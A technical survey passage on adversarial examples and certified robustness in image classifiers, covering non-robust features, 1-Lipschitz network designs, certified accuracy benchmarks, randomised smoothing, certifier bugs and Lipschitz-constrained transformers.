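Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real images contain many such patterns. They define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, where y is the label. A useful feature is non-robust if that average falls below zero once an adversary chooses the worst small change to each image.

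Their main experiment trained a network on adversarially perturbed images. They picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 image, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with the target. A picture that a person would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures, which looked mislabelled, still classified ordinary test images well. In a variant, every class had one fixed target, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and again obtained networks that generalised to ordinary images. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the real classes.

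This would explain why perturbations often transfer between networks trained on different images, since both networks learn the same patterns. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such patterns in medical images as well.

The experiment does not show that every adversarial perturbation works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge a counterexample by Nakkiran, who built perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs and looked for them by checking whether a perturbation also affects four copies of the network trained from different random starting weights. They then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training:

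| Perturbed images | Kept the false label | Returned to the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Attack designed not to transfer | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The second kind exploits chance properties of one set of weights. It made up a sizable share of successful attacks when the perturbation was very small, while larger perturbations mostly altered predictive patterns. This difference matters here because the attacks that succeed with the smallest perturbations reveal the steepest slopes.

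Ilyas and colleagues also built a "robustified" training set, with images reconstructed to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced some robustness, which supports their view that the data are part of the cause. But in Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way was only 2.0% accurate when each pixel value could change by up to eight steps, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. By the replication's measure, the robustified images still contained non-robust features.

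Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if few of them are active at once, but their directions then overlap. Slightly activating many overlapping features can add up to a strong false signal for another one, much as tiny pixel changes add up in a linear score. In small artificial networks, more overlap meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. For ResNet-18, they could only infer the overlap and had no way to change it, so the causal evidence does not extend to real image classifiers.

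They interpret the relabelling experiment differently. The perturbations activate mixtures of useful features that overlap inside the network, and a new network can learn from those mixtures even if no faint pattern in the original photographs corresponds to them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) brings the two views closer by finding that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features, which reduces overlap. The two explanations have different implications for accuracy, because flattening a steep direction discards information about the class if the direction follows a real pattern, but in principle need not reduce accuracy if the direction is an accident of the weights or of overlapping features.

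### What convolution adds

Linear classifiers and fully connected networks also have adversarial examples, so convolution is not necessary to produce them. Convolution contributes most clearly through shift invariance, which moved the decision boundary much closer to the images in the earlier example of two dots, but further away when the classes were made of waves.

Weight sharing also lowers the parameter count in the law of robustness, because Bubeck and Sellke count each shared weight once. For example, a network for CIFAR-10 images with one hidden layer of 64 convolutional filters, and a separate output weight for each of the layer's 65,536 values, has about 67,000 parameters, and √(nd/p) is 48. If every position had its own filter weights, the network would have 1.8 million parameters, and √(nd/p) would be 9. A convolutional layer therefore has less capacity for a smooth fit to noisy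 labels than an unshared layer of the same size. Shmalo's bound depends instead on the number of hyperplanes along which the function bends. Both layers can have 65,536 of these, so the bound is 0.9 in either case. The fivefold difference is in the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant, and neither theorem determines how far above that minimum training will end up.

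## Building a bound into the network, and what it costs

Ordinary training does not control a network's Lipschitz constant, so some researchers fix an upper limit before training starts. If every layer has a gain of at most 1, the product bound is also at most 1 at any depth, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. Its certified radius is the margin divided by √2, which can be computed in a single pass through the network. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the limit through the training loss, the layers or the optimiser.

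### Penalties, layers and optimisers

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F².

The penalty is zero only when all singular values of W equal 1, so that W preserves the length of every vector. If W is square, it is then orthogonal. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the penalty alone turns each singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. During training, however, the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from this solution, and there is time for only a few corrective steps after each update. The gains end up near 1, but no strict bound is guaranteed. If each of 50 layers has a gain of 1.05, the product of the gains is about 11.5. Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial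 Robustness*, point out that the original Parseval results show only slightly better robustness in most cases and worse in some.

The second approach prevents any layer from exceeding the limit. The optimiser adjusts free parameters θ, and a fixed formula turns them into weights with a gain of at most 1. The simplest formula is spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators. It divides the weights by their spectral norm. The filter (−1, 2, −1) has a gain of 4, so it becomes (−¼, ½, −¼). The new filter has a gain of 1, but it weakens every wave except the one that the original amplified most. Each such layer halves a wave that repeats every four positions, so ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size.

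An orthogonal layer avoids this loss, so many of the newer formulas produce orthogonal matrices. One is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. Evaluating the formula slows training, but for a fully connected layer the weights can be stored afterwards, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

The third approach starts with orthogonal weights and uses an optimiser that moves only between orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step follows a straight line, which leaves the set of orthogonal matrices. Suppose W is a 2 by 2 rotation matrix, and each step adds 0.1 times a copy of W turned by a right angle. Each step then multiplies the gain by √1.01, or by 145 over 1,000 steps. Turning W by 0.1 radians instead has almost the same effect in a single step and keeps the gain at 1. For larger matrices, the optimiser removes the part of the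 gradient that points off the set, then multiplies W by the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. Every rotation can be written as such an exponential. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent update that acts directly on the filters of a convolution.

### Normalising a convolution

Spectral normalisation needs the gain of the whole convolution. According to Liang and Huang, Miyato and colleagues arranged the filter weights in a matrix with one row per filter and used the norm of that matrix instead. For 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, this matrix has only 64 rows and 27 columns. Brau and colleagues, however, describe the method as using the gain of the convolution itself.

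The reshaped matrix describes how the filters respond to a single patch of the image. But each pixel appears in nine overlapping patches, so the combined norm of all the patches can be three times that of the image. For example, a single 3 by 3 filter whose weights all equal ⅓ reshapes to one row of norm 1, so the shortcut leaves it unchanged, yet it multiplies a constant image by 3. Ten such layers multiply the image by 59,049. Dividing every filter by a further 3 would be safe, but it would also shrink a filter with a single weight of 1, whose true gain is already 1.

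Trockman and Kolter's method of 2021 makes the convolution itself orthogonal, using the Fourier transform. For a layer with equally many input and output channels, it works as follows:

1. Transform the filters, which gives a square matrix θ̂(ω) at each frequency ω, with one row and one column per channel.
2. Subtract the conjugate transpose: A = θ̂ − θ̂*.
3. Compute Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, the Cayley transform of A.
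4. Transform the image, multiply it by Q at each frequency, and transform the result back.

Because A* = −A, the matrix Q preserves length. For example, with one channel, A = i·s for some real number s, and Q = (1 − i·s)/(1 + i·s). The numerator and denominator have the same absolute value, so |Q| = 1 at every frequency.

Take a signal of four values that wraps around, and a filter that outputs half of the next value. Its transform is ½e^(iω), so A = i · sin ω. At the four frequencies 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, Q equals 1, −i, 1 and i. Transforming Q back gives the filter

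(½, −½, ½, ½).

The original filter halved every signal. The new one preserves the Euclidean length of every signal. For example, it turns 1, 0, 0, 0 into ½, ½, ½, −½, which also has length 1.

In the example, a filter with one weight became a filter that covers the whole signal, and the same happens with images. Each layer therefore works in the frequency domain, which adds a Fourier transform and its inverse to the computation, even after training. With 64 channels and maps of 32 by 32 positions, each layer must also invert 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 at every training step, though about half are complex conjugates of the others and don't need to be inverted separately.

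### What ReLU loses under the constraint

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it erases any change to a unit that stays inactive. If no layer can amplify changes, later layers cannot make up for this loss.

ReLU layers with a gain of at most 1 cannot represent the absolute value |x|, even though it is 1-Lipschitz. A two-layer network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but the first layer's weights (1, −1) and the second layer's weights (1, 1) each have length √2. Dividing both by √2 gives ½|x|, and no two-layer network within the limit does better. Adding layers does not produce |x| exactly either. The slope can be 1 or −1 only if every ReLU layer passes on a change in x without shrinking it, so each unit the change reaches must be active for both positive and negative x. Those units then compute a linear function, which cannot bend at zero as |x| does.

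In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed a different activation, GroupSort, which divides the units into small groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only reorders values, so a small change in them keeps its length. A network with groups of two can compute |x|. The first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting turns them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |x|.

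Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the maximum norm and does not transfer directly to Euclidean distance. They know of no corresponding result for functions with several outputs, such as class scores.

ReLU also works if the layer keeps a direct path for its input. One such residual layer computes

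x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b).

The layer turns a change v in its input into v − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀDWv, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW/‖W‖² lie between 0 and 1, so the layer multiplies each eigenvector by a factor between −1 and 1. Its gain is therefore at most 1. An ordinary residual block with an inner gain of 1 has a bound of 2. With W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 · max(0, x), or −|x|. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded, closed region.

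### Training for wide margins

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make the certificates useful. Newhouse and colleagues cite a remark by Béthune and colleagues that dividing any classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant L makes it 1-Lipschitz. As explained earlier, this rescaling leaves every certified radius unchanged. To enlarge the radii, training has to widen the margins while the constant stays fixed.

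A common test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.141, for which a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.2. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.598 as the margin grows from 0 to 0.2. A hinge loss, max(0, √2 · ε − M), is more direct because it reaches zero exactly when the margin M certifies the target radius ε. A smoother alternative subtracts an offset from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature before applying cross-entropy. With a temperature of 0.05 and no offset, the loss at a margin of 0.2 is 0.018. At higher temperatures, the loss keeps falling appreciably as the margin widens further, which helps at large radii but reduces ordinary accuracy.

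*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduces GloRo, which adds an extra class meaning "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, so the network predicts it whenever the margin is too small to certify. Training the network to choose the correct class over this one makes certification part of the classification task. Later losses give less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target, so training concentrates on the rest.

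### Whether a global bound is too strict

Rosca and colleagues argue that imposing a Lipschitz bound over the entire input space wastes capacity, because it forces the function to be smooth where there are no data. They illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. A four-layer network with spectral normalisation and a bound of 1 separated the classes badly, while the same network with a gradient penalty near the data separated them well.

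Their follow-up weakens the argument. Raising the bound to 10 gave a much better fit, and so did scaling up the data's coordinates while keeping the bound at 1. Both changes allow a steeper function relative to the distance between the classes, but the bound still applies to the whole plane. This suggests that a bound of 1 was too small for the scale of the data, not that a global bound is too strict. The training loss may explain why the scale matters. If a point is 0.1 from the boundary, a 1-Lipschitz network can give it a margin of at most 0.14, so its two-class cross-entropy is at least 0.62 even when the prediction is right. Moving such a point to the correct side therefore reduces the loss only slightly. Lowering the temperature has the same effect on the loss as raising the bound.

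Liang and Huang give another example, the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1. Its slope reaches −4, so no 1-Lipschitz function can fit it well. This matters if the task is to predict the value of 1/x, but a classifier that only has to decide whether 1/x exceeds 1.5 can use the function ⅔ − x, whose slope is −1. This function has the same sign as 1/x − 1.5 everywhere on the interval, and its absolute value is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

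Global smoothness is also compatible with robustness when the classes are well separated. Yang and colleagues' distance-based classifier, described earlier, has a bounded slope everywhere and a certified radius around every training image. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* likewise proves that using a global Lipschitz constant does not limit the method in theory, but leaves open whether better bounds or training can achieve what the theory allows.

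Rosca and colleagues also object that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how different two images look, so even a perfectly enforced constraint may make the network smooth with respect to the wrong distance. None of these replies addresses that objection.

### Robust networks with large layer norms

Liang and Huang also question whether small layer norms help at all. They show that a network with huge layer norms can have a Lipschitz constant of 0. For example, the function max(0, −c · max(0, c · x)) is zero for every x, however large c is. They also prove that if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a network can classify every image correctly under all perturbations up to ε and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, because its steep parts lie away from the images.

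In their experiments, they capped the singular values of the layers in several networks trained on CIFAR-10, then attacked the networks by changing each pixel value by up to one step out of 255:

| Cap on singular values | VGG-11, accuracy under attack | ResNet-18, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 37.0% |
| 2.0 | 56.7% | 39.8% |
| 1.5 | 54.1% | 43.2% |
| 1.0 | 52.2% | 41.7% |
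| 0.5 | 48.8% | 35.2% |

Tighter caps made VGG-11 steadily less robust, while moderate caps helped ResNet-18. All the regularised networks had close to zero accuracy under changes of four steps. Adversarially trained networks, which withstood much larger changes, had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

These results are good evidence against using layer norms to judge or improve robustness in ordinary networks, but they are less relevant to 1-Lipschitz networks. ResNet-18 normally contains batch normalisation, which can undo a cap on the preceding convolution, and the training loss in these experiments did not reward wide margins in proportion to L. Liang and Huang left out GroupSort and orthogonal convolutions because these change the architecture. Certified networks need small norms because the product bound can't certify a network with large norms, even if it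 is robust.

In one test, a published network with orthogonal convolutions had an accuracy of 8.4% when each pixel value could change by up to eight steps, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained network at the time. Changing every value by eight steps moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of 1.74, while certified networks are usually designed for radii of 0.14 to 0.42. The result shows that their protection does not extend far beyond the certified range.

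### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracy for 1-Lipschitz networks on the usual benchmarks. Its network, also called LipNeXt, replaces convolutions with shifts. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels at each position, a quarter of the channels move by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and the transposed matrix mixes the channels back. The network then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Every step has a gain of 1, and stacking many layers lets information travel across the image. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

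Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves every length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem holds for small filters on images of normal size, but it can fail when the filter is as wide as the image, as with the filter (½, −½, ½, ½) from the worked example. LipNeXt also adds a learned value at each position, which improves accuracy but breaks exact translation covariance.

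The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2025 that uses orthogonal convolutions. All radii are Euclidean:

| Dataset and radius | BRONet, accuracy | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, accuracy | LipNeXt, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 63.6% | 55.2% |
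| CIFAR-100, 108/255 | 61.6% | 27.2% | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | – | – | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. It has 512 million parameters on the CIFAR datasets and 2 billion on ImageNet, compared with 68 million and 86 million for BRONet. When both had about 65 million parameters and trained without extra images, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same. LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 0.6 points higher at 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255. On ImageNet, BRONet had the advantage of training on extra images generated by a diffusion model, which LipNeXt did not use.

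On CIFAR-10, such generated images raised the certified accuracy of one LipNeXt model at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%. Without them, enlarging the network beyond some point raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

The accuracy lost to the bound depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reaches 92.7% accuracy, close to the 93.8% of the ordinary network that Yang and colleagues tested. On ImageNet it reaches 57.0%, which is 25 points below the unmodified ConvNeXt described earlier. The certified radii are also small. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one step moves the image farther than 36/255, and changing every value by two steps moves it slightly farther than 108/255. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a change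 of one step everywhere is a distance of 1.52, which is outside even a radius of 1.

Training a 1-Lipschitz network now takes little more time per pass through the data than its size would suggest. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 10.5 minutes for BRONet, 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters and 17.8 minutes for one with 2 billion. BRONet computes its convolutions with Fourier transforms, which require complex numbers at higher precision, while LipNeXt uses ordinary matrix products in a low-precision format.

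LipNeXt's optimiser saves time by approximating the matrix exponential. For the smallest updates, it uses I + A + ½A². Where the exact exponential would only rotate a vector by an angle θ, this approximation also stretches it by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). With θ = 0.035, each update raises the gain by about 0.00002%. These increases add up, so the optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

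### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

Adversarial training, described earlier, trains the network on perturbed images but puts no limit on its Lipschitz constant. The search for perturbations can miss the worst one, both in training and in testing. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, so if the certificate is correct, no attack can push the network's accuracy below it.

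The best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues mention reaches 74% accuracy under attack. Training it took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to the same study's scaling law, accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations. Brau and colleagues give no norm or radius for the 74% figure, so it cannot be compared with the certified results in the table.

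Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without constraining the network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the two most common classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With two classes, the worst case is a flat boundary between them. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the image is 1.28σ from the boundary. Smoothing also amounts to a Lipschitz constraint: Ψ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever network lies underneath.

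The true probabilities are unknown, so one has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network assigns all 1,000 noisy copies of an image to the same class. If we allow a 0.1% chance of error, the lower bound on p_A is 0.993, which certifies a radius of 1.23. With 10,000 copies, all assigned to the same class, the radius rises only to 1.60. At this error rate, a test set of 10,000 images could contain around ten false certificates. Hu and colleagues note that certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, and that most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one pass, and its guarantee involves no sampling error.

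Smoothing can be applied to any classifier, but the classifier must be able to recognise noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for one smoothing method on CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, so the radii are not comparable with Euclidean ones. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 55.7% with training on noisy images and 10.6% with ordinary training, which is about what guessing among ten classes achieves. The paper's own method replaces much of the sampling with calculation and makes certification nearly ten times as fast.

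*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks together as the best current methods for certifying against Euclidean perturbations. It mentions a hybrid by Delattre and colleagues that applies smoothing to a Lipschitz network. Smoothing suits a large existing model when computing time is plentiful, while a 1-Lipschitz network suits a system that must certify each prediction immediately.

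### Errors in certifiers

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is flawed. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published GloRo software.

The most serious mistake was in the power method used to calculate the Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the mistake made the software compute a far smaller constant. The software then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of these certified images.

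The second flaw was that the software certified, at any radius, any image whose class scores were all equal, although the slightest change can break such a tie. An adversary can find these images by gradient search. The third flaw was that rounding could reduce the computed constant to zero when the weights were tiny. Even without these flaws, the power method can underestimate the gain.

Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. It bounds each layer's gain from above with Gram iteration, and uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The extra safety reduced certified accuracy very little:

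| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Loss compared with GloRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 0.03 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 0.22 points |

Certifying a prediction took about 8 milliseconds, but computing the bounds beforehand took 20 minutes for the clothing network and hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which explains the low CIFAR-10 figure. LipNeXt certifies 81.7% at the same radius, but without a verified program. Some rounding problems also remain because the proof assumes the network computes with real numbers. Brau and colleagues raise the same concern about LipNeXt, whose low-precision arithmetic makes the guarantee depend on every stage of the computation.

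### Lipschitz-constrained transformers

Transformers need changes to their architecture before they can have any global bound, since standard attention has no finite gain. Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with three main changes. They divided the dot products in attention by the vector length d instead of √d, which bounds the layer's gain as long as its inputs stay bounded. They removed layer normalisation. And in a network with N residual layers, they replaced x + φ(x) with

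((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · φ(x).

If the inner layers φ have a gain of at most 1, so does this weighted average, no matter how many layers are stacked. If φ has a larger gain, the bound can still grow rapidly with depth.

Their largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text. The accuracies below are for that task:

| Model | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy |
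|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 39.4% |
| Layer norms of at most 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Layer norms of at most 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Layer norms of at most 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also trained on four times as much text as the unconstrained one. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate, but the true constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. The constrained models trained stably without the usual stabilising layers, whereas the same architecture diverged without limits on its weights.

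On the easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a transformer with about 2 million parameters reached 60% accuracy under a tighter bound, with a Lipschitz constant below 2. Its loss was lower than a larger standard model's, though the larger model may not have been well tuned. In all these models, the bound applies to changes in the vectors that represent tokens. Replacing a word can change these vectors greatly, so a small constant does not guarantee that the output will stay similar when the wording changes.

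As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.
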